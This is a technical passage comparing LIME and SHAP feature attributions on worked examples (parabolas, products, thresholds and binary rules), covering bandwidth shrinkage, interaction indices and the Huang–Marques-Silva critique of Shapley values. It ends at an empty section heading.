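Unbinned LIME recovered the slopes of the linear function exactly, but it underestimates the slope of a parabola because its samples are centred on the mean of the data, not on the point being explained.

Measure x₁ in standard deviations, so that the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The samples then follow a bell curve centred on 0, and their weights follow a second bell curve, centred on the point. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, with its centre somewhere between theirs. Garreau and von Luxburg give that centre as

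(ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the samples, ξ is the point explained and ν is the bandwidth. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 this is ξ / (1 + ν²). The neighbourhood to which LIME fits its surrogate is therefore centred closer to the mean than the point is.

Call the centre m and write each sample as x₁ = m + u, where u is as often negative as positive. Then x₁² = m² + 2mu + u². The first part is constant. The last part rises equally on both sides of the centre, so it does not tilt the fitted line. Only 2mu does, and it gives the line a slope of 2m. The other input makes no difference, because the weights leave x₁ and x₂ independent. Unbinned LIME therefore gives x₁ the coefficient

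2x₁ / (1 + ν²),

which is the average slope of the curve over the weighted neighbourhood.

With the library's bandwidth of 0.75√d, ν² is 0.5625 times the number of inputs. With two inputs, the estimate is 47 per cent of the true slope. At B, where x₁ = 1.9 and the true slope is 3.8, LIME gives 1.79, which is the true slope at x₁ = 0.89. With ten inputs, the estimate falls to 15 per cent of the true slope, even if the function ignores the other eight, solely because the bandwidth is wider.

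| x₁ | True slope | Marginal SHAP | Binned LIME | Unbinned LIME, 2 inputs | Unbinned LIME, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | −3.8 | 2.28 | 1.33 | −1.79 | −0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.32 | −1.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1.155 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 1.79 | 0.57 |

The shrinkage can also change the ranking, because it affects the curved input, x₁, but leaves x₂ with its correct slope of 1. At B, x₁ has a much steeper slope than x₂, but with ten inputs LIME estimates it at 0.57 and ranks x₁ below x₂. Three unused inputs, for five in total, are enough to make the two estimates equal. Adding unused inputs doesn't change the SHAP values or the binned LIME scores.

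Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, had already argued that LIME tends to obscure inputs that matter locally and favour those that matter globally. They attributed this to its sampling from the whole dataset. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then plotted the straight boundary that LIME's surrogate drew for each of three predictions. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near the three points. They also measured how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classes inside spheres of different sizes around the explained point. It did worse in small spheres than in large ones, although a local method should do better close to the point.

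A narrower bandwidth can make the estimate more accurate. Laugel and colleagues reduced the bandwidth from 1.06 to 0.5 in one example, and the same change would raise the estimate for x₁² from 47 to 80 per cent of the true slope. On the crescents, a bandwidth tuned for the dataset raised the average fidelity in small spheres from 0.89 to 0.96. On four real datasets the gain was at most 0.03, and on one of them fidelity fell. Laugel and colleagues' own method finds the nearest point that the model puts in the other class and draws its samples around that point. It scored highest on all five datasets, but it needs a class boundary, which a function such as x₁² + x₂ does not have.

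Narrowing the bandwidth also reduces the effective number of samples. To recover 90 per cent of the slope of x₁², LIME needs a bandwidth of one third of a standard deviation. With that bandwidth and two inputs, 5,000 weighted samples carry about as much information as 950 unweighted ones at the mean of the data, where samples are densest. With ten inputs, they carry about as much as one, because almost every sample is far from the point in at least one input. The weights would also be so small that the ridge penalty, which has little effect at the default bandwidth, would pull the coefficients almost to zero. With this way of sampling, the bandwidth therefore has to widen somewhat as inputs are added.

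Centring the samples on the point being explained works better. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a version of LIME that draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the point and weights them equally. They proved that with enough samples its coefficients equal the attributions from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For x₁² this average is 2x₁ however widely the samples spread, because the steeper slopes on one side of the point offset the shallower ones on the other, so the coefficient is no longer shrunk. LIME's `sample_around_instance` setting gives the same result on this function, though it keeps LIME's usual weights.

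Centring does not help with every curve. For x₁³ at x₁ = 0, the true slope is 0, but the curve increases with x₁ on both sides. With two inputs and the library's bandwidth, LIME with centred samples gives a slope of 2.1. This error depends on the width of the neighbourhood, so running LIME at several bandwidths would reveal it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) similarly proposes varying the level of locality, rather than assuming that one level is right, and paying attention to coverage, which is how much of the input range a surrogate holds for. A coefficient that stays the same as the neighbourhood grows suggests a straight response, although a parabola with centred samples would also give a constant coefficient.

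Agarwal and colleagues consider it an advantage that their version of LIME gives scores that change gradually between nearby points, while scores from binned LIME can jump. They proved a limit on how fast their scores can change when the function's gradient is bounded, and the limit tightens as the samples spread out. This stability helps against noise, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. For x₁², the correct score changes by 2 for every unit of x₁, so a score that changed more slowly would be wrong.

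### Rebuilding predictions from the scores

If SHAP values trace a function's curves, we should be able to rebuild the function from them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried this with four kinds of trained model on 13 real datasets. They split each input's range into 20 bins holding equal numbers of cases, averaged the SHAP values in each bin and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they added up the curves' values at its inputs, and they compared the result with the model's own prediction.

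Selbæk and Hammer ran LIME without binning the inputs, so its scores were slopes. To make these comparable with SHAP values, they multiplied each slope by the input's distance from its mean. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the model's predictions (R² = 0.798), and those rebuilt from LIME accounted for 54 per cent (R² = 0.540). When they used a regression to rescale each curve by a constant, R² rose only to 0.823 for SHAP but to 0.762 for LIME, because LIME's curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong sizes.

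The small coefficients are more likely to come mainly from the bandwidth than from ridge regression, the cause Selbæk and Hammer give. With their 1,000 samples and the default bandwidth, the ridge penalty would lower the coefficient of x₁ in the two-input example by less than 1 per cent, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty had similarly little effect in the binned version. Selbæk and Hammer's method would turn LIME's slope for x₁² into the contribution 2x₁² / (1 + ν²), which is 0.94x₁² with two inputs but only 0.30x₁² with ten. For a model that computes x₁² and ignores nine other inputs, the rebuilt predictions would have an R² of 0.51, and stretching the curve would raise it to 1. The datasets had between 5 and 57 input columns, enough for severe shrinkage wherever a model's response was curved. Selbæk and Hammer did not vary the bandwidth, so nobody has tested this explanation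 on their data.

The figure of 0.94x₁² for two inputs is close to the true x₁² only because two errors nearly cancel. Multiplying the true slope by the distance from the mean gives 2x₁², twice the real term, because the parabola is steeper at x₁ than it is on average between the mean and x₁. LIME's slope is a little less than half the true one, which brings the result down to 0.94x₁². Multiplying slopes by distances is therefore not a reliable way to calculate contributions on curved functions, even if the slopes are exact.

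A partial dependence plot is a simpler way to get the curve, since it needs no Shapley calculation. It shows the average prediction when one input is held at each value in turn. For x₁² + x₂, the plot for x₁ is the parabola. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the inputs are independent, adding up these curves gives the best additive summary of any model. In their five synthetic designs with independent inputs, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where inputs were correlated, SHAP led by 0.096.

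### Averages over many points

Users often want one importance score per input for the whole model, and a common choice is the mean absolute SHAP value. Absolute values are needed because each input's SHAP values in this function average zero over the data. The next table averages the other scores in the same way.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.03 | 1.00 |
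| Share of the output's variance | 52% | 48% |
| Mean absolute binned LIME score | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Mean absolute unbinned LIME score, 2 inputs | 0.94 | 1 |
| Mean absolute unbinned LIME score, 10 inputs | 0.30 | 1 |

The slopes make x₁ twice as important as x₂. SHAP and the variance shares rate the two almost equally because both measures compare the output with its average. As with single predictions, the slopes are the better guide to which input the output is more sensitive to. Unbinned LIME should agree with the slopes, but it ranks x₂ first, narrowly with two inputs and by a factor of more than three with ten.

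The averages also depend on the data. If x₁ ranged only from −1 to 1, its mean absolute SHAP value would drop from 1.03 to 0.26, while that of x₂ would stay at 1. The mean absolute slope of x₁ would drop from 2 to 1. The function would be the same, so a low average for an input does not show that the input would have little effect in a population where it has a wider range.

Averaging also discards the shape of the response. The straight line 1.03x₁ has the same mean absolute SHAP value as x₁², but raising x₁ always raises the line's output, while it lowers the parabola's output for half the data. Selbæk and Hammer showed how much of the information in the scores is in the shape by shuffling each SHAP curve's binned values along the input's range. This kept the sizes of the effects but attached them to the wrong input values. The R² of the rebuilt predictions fell from 0.798 to −0.416, worse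 than predicting the model's average every time. Because each bin holds about the same number of cases, the mean absolute height of every curve hardly changed, and a bar chart of those means would have looked the same after the shuffle.

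## A product of two inputs

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is not a sum of one-input terms, so its inputs have no centred contributions to compare with their scores. Its average over the data is 0, and its output is 0.19 at both A and B. The slope for each input equals the value of the other input, so at B, where x₁ = 1.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the slopes are 0.1 for x₁ and 1.9 for x₂.

SHAP gives the two inputs equal scores. Learning only that x₁ = 1.9 doesn't change the expected output, because x₂ averages 0 and 1.9 × 0 = 0. Learning only x₂ doesn't change it either. The output reaches 0.19 only when both inputs are known, so the input revealed second gets the full 0.19. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 0.095. In general, each input gets x₁x₂/2. A and B therefore have the same two scores, although their slopes are swapped.

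The SHAP values of x₁ at many points traced a parabola for x₁² + x₂, but they form a cloud for the product because they also depend on x₂. At x₁ = 1.9, they range from −1.9 to 1.9. Comparing SHAP values at neighbouring points no longer gives the slope either. Raising x₂ at B from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.19 to the output but only 0.095 to the SHAP value of x₂. The other 0.095 goes to the SHAP value of x₁, even though x₁ has not changed.

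Unbinned LIME gives about 0.05 for x₁ and 0.89 for x₂. It shrinks both slopes to 47 per cent of their true values, as it did for the parabola, so x₂ still scores 19 times as high as x₁.

### Binned LIME and the bandwidth

For a product of one-input factors, Garreau and von Luxburg derived a closed form for the binned coefficients. Let w = exp(−1/2ν²) be the factor by which a sample's weight falls for each bin it misses. Let aⱼ be the average of factor j over the point's own bin, and sⱼ its average over all p bins after multiplying the values in the wrong bins by w. With c the average weight per input, as before, the coefficient is

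βⱼ = (s₁s₂⋯s_d / c^d) · [pc / (pc − 1)] · (aⱼc / sⱼ − 1).

For x₁x₂ with four bins, aⱼ is the centre mⱼ of the point's bin. The four centres add up to zero, so the other three add up to −mⱼ, which makes sⱼ = mⱼ(1 − w)/4. Since c = (1 + 3w)/4, the three parts of the formula become

m₁m₂(1 − w)² / (1 + 3w)², (1 + 3w) / 3w and 4w / (1 − w),

and their product is

β₁ = β₂ = (4/3) · m₁m₂ · (1 − w) / (1 + 3w).

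Binned LIME therefore also gives the two inputs equal scores. At B, the bin centres are 1.5 and 0.5, w is 0.64 with the library's bandwidth, and each input gets 0.12. This is close to the SHAP value of 0.095 by coincidence, because the score depends on the bandwidth, which had no effect on the scores for sums. As the bandwidth grows, w approaches 1 and both scores approach zero. With equal weights, x₂ averages 0 both inside and outside x₁'s bin, so the product does too, and x₁ gets a score of zero. At finite bandwidths, x₁'s score is nonzero only because samples in x₂'s own bin get extra weight.

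Adding eight inputs that the function ignores would widen the default bandwidth enough to raise w to 0.91, and the scores at B would fall to 0.023 each. The random error with 5,000 samples is about 0.04, so chance would often decide the sign. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths because they found that coefficients can change sign in a complicated way at smaller ones. On this function, following that advice would shrink the scores almost to zero. They also write that all coefficients vanish as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, but their formula gives 1 for each input at B in that limit. In the software, the ridge penalty would pull these coefficients to zero.

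### Changing the background data

Now let both inputs range from −1 to 3, so that each averages 1 instead of 0. The function and the point B stay the same.

| Scores at B | x₁, averages 0 | x₂, averages 0 | x₁, averages 1 | x₂, averages 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.495 | −1.305 |
| Binned LIME | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.63 | −0.71 |
| Unbinned LIME | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.42 |

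The SHAP value of x₂ has changed sign and is now larger in magnitude than that of x₁. Two terms from *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) help explain why. An input's standalone effect is the change it makes when the other inputs keep their background values. Its in-context effect is the change it makes when the other inputs have their values at the point being explained. With two inputs, the SHAP value is the average of these effects. Setting x₁ to 1.9 adds 0.9 when x₂ averages 1 but only 0.09 when x₂ is 0.1, for an average of 0.495. Setting x₂ to 0.1 subtracts 0.9 when x₁ averages 1 and 1.71 when x₁ is 1.9, for an average of −1.305.

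For any pair of averages μ₁ and μ₂, the same calculation gives

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂),

and the mirror image for φ₂. The sign of an input's attribution therefore depends on which side of its average the input lies, as it did for linear functions, and also on the value and the average of the other input. A score of −1.305 for x₂ means that 0.1 is a low value to have when x₁ is high. It doesn't mean that raising x₂ would lower the output, which would in fact rise by 0.19 for every 0.1. Binned LIME changes sign in the same way, while the unbinned coefficients keep the sign of the slopes but change in size, because the samples now centre on 1.

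Only the averages of the background data matter for this function. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that a single row of averages can replace the whole background sample if the inputs are independent and the function is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. The replacement would fail for x₁², because squaring the average of x₁ does not give the average of x₁².

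They also split the function into a main effect for each input and an interaction effect for the pair. For x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the main effect of x₁ is μ₂(x₁ − μ₁), and the interaction is (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂). With averages of 0, the main effects at B are zero and the interaction is the whole 0.19. With averages of 1, the main effects are 0.9 and −0.9, and the interaction is −0.81. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) states the general rule that such a split is unique only once the reference distribution is fixed. How much of a prediction comes from interaction therefore depends partly on the background data.

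### Equal shares

The SHAP value of each input is its main effect plus half the interaction, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates on synthetic data with two inputs. At B with averages of 1, the interaction is −0.81, so the SHAP values are 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.495 and −0.9 − 0.405 = −1.305. When more inputs interact, each gets an equal share of the joint effect, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes.

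Equal shares follow from the symmetry axiom. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states that two players that always have the same contribution must receive equal attributions. With averages of 0, x₁ alone and x₂ alone both leave the value at 0, so the axiom applies. Local accuracy fixes the total at 0.19, so each input receives 0.095.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that local accuracy, missingness and consistency do not imply symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable inputs get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee had thought that these three properties made symmetry redundant. The counterexample is the product x₁x₂x₃, explained at a point where all three inputs are 1. A method can give the third input 1 and the others 0 and still satisfy all three properties. Changing the inputs from a baseline of 0 to 1 in a fixed order has this result, because the output stays at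 0 until the last one changes. Symmetry is therefore a separate requirement, and not every SHAP method meets it. Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks, applies the Shapley formula one layer at a time. If a network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃, the attributions would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the three inputs are interchangeable.

Two inputs with equal values can get different scores even when the function is symmetric. If x₁ averages 0, x₂ averages 1, and both are 1.9 at the point being explained, the SHAP values for the product are 2.755 for x₁ and 0.855 for x₂. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* treats a similar case, the sum of two inputs with different averages, as a violation of symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) disagrees because the symmetry axiom applies to the values v(S), which are not symmetric when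 the averages differ. The second reading fits the purpose of SHAP better, because an input further from its usual value has done more to make the prediction unusual.

A separate dispute is whether equal shares mislead people. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, whose inputs each average 0, at the point where every input is 1. SHAP gives each input an attribution of 1. They accept that this is a sensible way to divide the change in the prediction, but object that changing x₂ or x₃ would have twice the impact of changing x₁.

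The observation is right, since the slopes are 1, 2 and 2, but equal sharing is not the cause. SHAP also misranked the slopes of 3x₁ + x₂ at A, where the inputs do not interact. No method could give every input its full impact and keep local accuracy. Resetting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and resetting either of the others lowers it by 2. These impacts total 5, but the prediction is only 3 above the average. In one sense, equal shares even describe the effect of a change correctly, because raising either factor of a product by 10 per cent raises the product by 10 per cent.

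A better objection to the equal shares is that they don't show that each input's effect depends on the other input. The linear function 0.05x₁ + 0.95x₂ also has an output of 0.19 at B and SHAP values of 0.095 for each input, so a reader couldn't distinguish it from the product using the scores. Yet changing x₁ to 0 would halve the linear function's output and reduce the product to 0.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

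One remedy is to report the interaction separately. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual definition, which goes back to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999. For inputs i and j out of n, the Shapley interaction index is

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither input. The second bracket measures how much the two add together beyond what they add separately. With only two inputs the sum has one term. At B with averages of 0 it is 0.19 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.19, and the main effects are zero. This separates the product from the linear function above, whose interaction is zero.

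*TN-SHAP-G* interprets a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. That interpretation fails at B when the averages are 1, because the index is −0.81 although x₁ and x₂ can't substitute for each other in a product. Oh warns that the sign depends on the reference distribution, since a term c·xᵢxⱼ has the interaction c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ). With the same averages, the function −x₁x₂ also has an interaction of −0.81 where both inputs are 1.9, so the value doesn't determine the sign of c.

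Pairwise scores accurately identify which inputs interact. Oh tested several on functions of eight inputs between 0 and 1, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ and 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃. He applied them first to the true functions and then to three kinds of model trained on noisy samples from them: a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network. On the true functions, k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index that restores local accuracy, always ranked the interacting pairs above all others and gave the other pairs exactly zero. Its values had a correlation of 0.98 with the formula for the interaction and the right sign in 97.6 per cent of cases. The errors probably come from the background sample of 100 rows, whose averages differ slightly from the true ones.

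For a function with n real interacting pairs, 94 to 95 per cent of the n pairs that k-SII ranked highest on the trained models were real. Some of the errors may come from the models, which can learn interactions that the original function lacks. The H-statistic, an older measure that describes a whole model at once, found every real pair in the random forest but only 54 per cent in the boosted trees and 15 per cent in the neural network.

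An interaction value also does not show how the interaction changes each input's effect. At B with averages of 1, the same −0.81 shrinks the effect of x₁ from 0.9 to 0.09 and enlarges that of x₂ from −0.9 to −1.71. Oh's method labels x₁ "gated", because the context weakens its effect without replacing it, and x₂ "amplified". In tests on trained models whose underlying rule was known, the method's labels were right in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. Labels based only on the size and sign of interaction values were right in about half, because size and sign do not distinguish gating from redundancy, where another input does the same job. Adding the combined attribution of all the other inputs raised the accuracy of the k-SII labels to 88 to 91 per cent. The Shapley values therefore contain the missing information, but a user has to combine them to get it.

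Pairwise scores make an explanation longer. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, which makes 55 scores with the main effects, and scoring groups of every size would make 1,023. If the scores stop at pairs, the effect of a larger product still has to be shared among smaller groups. In x₁x₂x₃, with averages of 0 and every input at 1, the output of 1 belongs to all three inputs together, because no pair changes the output without the third. An explanation limited to single inputs and pairs has to divide that 1 among their scores. k-SII gives each pair 1/2 and each single input −1/6. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced an index that gives each pair 1/3 and each single input 0. Both sets of scores add up to 1.

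*TT-FSI* (2026) favours a third index, Faithful Shapley Interaction, whose scores give the best fit to the values v(S) under Shapley's weights. The fit is exact if no interaction is larger than the chosen size. For x₁x₂x₃ with scores only up to pairs, the fit isn't exact, and the index gives the same scores as k-SII, 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each single input. It is hard to explain why an input equal to 1 in a product of ones should have a negative score of its own.

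### Scores for groups of inputs

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, avoids splitting credit between interacting inputs. It groups inputs that interact within the function and gives each group one score, the change in v when all its members become known. For x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point above, x₁ gets 1 and the group of x₂ and x₃ gets 2.

The method finds the groups by checking whether the joint effect of two sets of inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than a threshold. If it does, the method splits one set in half and repeats the check until it has isolated the inputs responsible for the difference. The number of checks grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, whereas an exact Shapley calculation has to evaluate every subset of inputs.

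Sivill and Flach compared Shapley values and Shapley Sets with a known truth on three functions of seven independent inputs, built from products, ratios, sines and signs. They calculated exact Shapley values for 100 points. Shapley Sets had an average error of 0.000 on all three functions, while the Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540.

Those errors depend on Sivill and Flach's definition of the truth, which assigned the full value of a group to each of its members. For 2x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1, the correct answer was 2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The Shapley values of 1 and 1 would each count as wrong by 1, although they add up to the prediction of 2 and the values defined as true add up to 4. The experiment shows that the search found the right groups, but it can't show that equal shares are mistaken, because any division of a group's value would have been scored as wrong.

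Grouping has a clear drawback for x₁x₂ itself, because both inputs fall into one group and its score of 0.19 is just the prediction minus the average. Sivill and Flach concede that a single score for x₁x₂x₃ is not useful as an explanation. They also found that the groups varied greatly with the threshold when they used conditional value functions. Trained models may often produce very large groups. In Oh's tests of six kinds of model on California house prices, with eight inputs, interactions were active for 78 to 90 per cent of the inputs across the predictions he examined.

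## Thresholds and logical rules

A decision tree consists of rules such as f(x₁, x₂) = 1 when x₁ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This function averages 0.375 over the data, because 1.5 of the 4 units in the range of x₁ lie above the threshold. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The table covers only x₁ because x₂ correctly scores zero in every case.

| x₁ | Output | Slope | Marginal SHAP | Binned LIME | Unbinned LIME |
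|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.167 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.167 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0.46 |

SHAP returns the centred contribution, which is the output minus 0.375. Binned LIME gives the same score, +0.167, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₁ = 0.9, although the outputs are 0 and 1. Both points lie in the bin from 0 to 1, which the threshold cuts in half, so the output averages 0.5 across LIME's samples from that bin. The other three bins average 0, 0 and 1, or 0.333 together, and the score is 0.5 minus 0.333. A reader who sees +0.167 at x₁ = 0.1 will conclude that this value of x₁ raises the output, when the output there is 0, the lowest possible value.

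LIME's score depends on where the threshold falls within the bin. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, fewer than 5 per cent of the samples from the bin exceed it, because LIME draws most of them near the bin's centre. The score for the whole bin becomes −0.29. At x₁ = 0.95, the output is 1 and the SHAP value is +0.725, but the LIME score is still negative.

Using more bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten bins and the threshold back at 0.5, the scores at 0.1 and 0.9 are −0.43 and +0.69, which have the right signs. But the threshold falls inside the bin from 0.4 to 0.8, so points between 0.4 and 0.5 get a score of +0.50 even though their output is 0.

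Unbinned LIME fits a sloping line through the step and reports a positive coefficient at every point. This is wrong as an estimate of the slope, but it is more useful than the correct slope of 0, which doesn't show that a higher x₁ can ever raise the output. The same problem applies to trees, whose slope is 0 almost everywhere.

### Flat regions in decision trees

Garreau and von Luxburg extended their formula for binned LIME to trees, which divide the input space into rectangles and predict a constant in each. LIME scores an input by comparing two weighted averages of the tree's predictions. One average covers the rectangles that fall in the same bin as the point for that input, however far away they are in the other inputs. The other covers the remaining rectangles.

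Garreau and von Luxburg showed the consequence with a tree trained on a function of two inputs that is flat except for one bump. They explained a point near the bump and two points far from it. The first input kept a high score at both distant points, even though the tree's predictions around them were flat, because their values for that input fell in the same bin as the bump. They did not consider this behaviour desirable.

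In a small example using the shared setup, the output is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both above 1, and 0 otherwise. At the point (1.5, −1.5), the output is 0 and stays 0 unless x₂ rises by more than 2.5. Binned LIME nevertheless gives x₁ a score of +0.22 and x₂ −0.11 for this point.

Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible with many inputs, because a point then rarely lines up with a distant bump. This holds for bumps confined in many inputs at once, but each rectangle of a tree with three levels of splits is confined in at most three inputs, however many the data contain. Adding eight unused inputs to the example raises the score of x₁ from 0.22 to 0.24. Garreau and von Luxburg also suggest basing sample weights on more than the number of bins missed, which might help because that number does not reflect how far away the bump is.

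SHAP produces this artefact too. At the same point, it gives x₁ a score of +0.094 and x₂ a score of −0.156. Learning that x₁ is 1.5 raises the expected output from 1/16 to 1/4, so x₁ gets credit when it is added first. When x₂ is added first, the output is already certain to be 0 and x₁ adds nothing. x₁ therefore has a nonzero score even though it is logically irrelevant to the prediction, which the value of x₂ alone guarantees.

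### One input that settles the output

The lending rule from the first section raises the same issue with two yes-or-no inputs. Let x₁ be 1 for a high income and x₂ be 1 for a guarantor. Each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two are independent. The output is 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. The applicant has a high income and no guarantor, so the point is (1, 0).

| Known inputs | Average output |
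|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, for an average of 3/8. Learning x₂ subtracts 1/4 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, for an average of −1/8.

LIME needs no bins for such inputs and records only whether each sample has the same value as the applicant. With the library's bandwidth, it gives 0.61 to the income and −0.39 to the missing guarantor. Both methods therefore count the missing guarantor against an applicant whom the rule would have approved with or without a guarantor.

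As in the first section, the income alone guarantees approval, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. A minimal sufficient set, such as {x₁} here, guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary inputs. One can also look for the smallest sets of inputs whose alteration could change the output. By a known duality result, the inputs that appear in these sets are the same ones that appear in the minimal sufficient sets. An irrelevant input is therefore never needed to keep or change the prediction.

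### The critique by Huang and Marques-Silva

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared exact Shapley values with relevance and concluded that the values mislead. They used the value function above, with independent inputs and all combinations equally likely, so sampling error does not affect their results.

In one of their examples, the output is x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. At the point (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. All three inputs are relevant, but x₁ has a Shapley value of exactly 0. If only x₂ is known, learning that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output by 1/4, because the output is then x₂. If only x₃ is known, learning that x₁ is 1 lowers the expected output by 1/4, because the output then no longer depends on x₃. These two contributions cancel, and adding x₁ to the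 other sets changes nothing.

The most damaging example, from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), has four binary inputs. The output is 1 in 3 of the 16 possible cases, those where x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Changing any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ would make it 1, while changing x₁ would have no effect, so the only minimal sufficient set is {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

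The Shapley value of x₁ averages over the sets of inputs that could be known before it:

- With nothing known, learning x₁ = 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. This has weight 1/4.
- With one or two of the other inputs known, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. There are six such sets, each with weight 1/12.
- With all three others known, the output is already certain and x₁ adds 0.

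The only irrelevant input gets a total of 3/64 + 6/48 = 0.172, the largest score in absolute value. The other inputs each get −0.120.

The signs of the scores partly justify them. The positive score means that x₁ = 0 made an output of 1 more likely, so a user looking for what kept the output at 0 would pick the three negative scores, which belong to the relevant inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because x₁ can neither produce the 0 nor prevent it. They also found 7,632 functions with a point where an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one of the same sign, so the defence does not cover every case.

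LIME does worse on this example. It gives x₁ a score of 0.41 and each of the others +0.10. The positive score for x₂ suggests that keeping x₂ at 0 raises the output, but setting x₂ to 1 is one of the three ways to raise it.

### How common the conflicts are

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs at all 16 points. They mainly reported the share of functions with a conflict in at least one point. The right-hand column below instead divides their counts by the total number of predictions, 1,048,544.

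| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.7% | see below |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input scores zero | 11.9% | at most 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input scores above zero in size while a relevant one scores zero | 4.0% | at most 0.5% |
| An irrelevant input ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

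The first row needs a separate count because one prediction can have several irrelevant inputs. The study found 781,696 irrelevant inputs with a non-zero score. A direct count over the same functions gives 816,384 irrelevant inputs in total, so about 96 per cent of them had a non-zero score. A non-zero Shapley value is therefore almost no evidence that an input is relevant. Serious misrankings are much rarer than the shares of functions suggest, and the worst case occurs in about one prediction in 630.

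Most functions in this census are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to learn. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten binary inputs. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 3 to 59 per cent of predictions, depending on the dataset. On two datasets, irrelevant inputs filled most of the top two or three places in about a quarter of predictions. No relevant input scored zero. These results are better evidence of a practical problem than the census, though all six models were small and had only binary inputs.

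They separately criticised the SHAP software, whose ranking matched the exact one in only 3.5 per cent of 3,200 predictions. Subset sampling probably did not cause the mismatch, because Kernel SHAP's default settings cover every subset of ten inputs. The background data, the version of SHAP, or ties between inputs with equal exact scores could each have changed the ranking.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that the conflicts also occur with larger numbers of inputs by giving recipes for building such functions. One recipe adds an input that switches between a strict rule and a lenient one. For an applicant who fails both, the switch is irrelevant, but the lenient setting still gets a positive score because it would help other applicants. The recipes reveal little about how common such functions are. For four inputs, the paper's lower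 bound is 249 functions in which an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score, while the census found 65,320.

The abstract of *A Refutation* limits its criticism to importance in rule-based explanations, while *Explainability is NOT a Game* makes the broader claim that the whole concept is fundamentally flawed. The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation* in 2023, and the paper recommends reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

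### Average contribution as a defence

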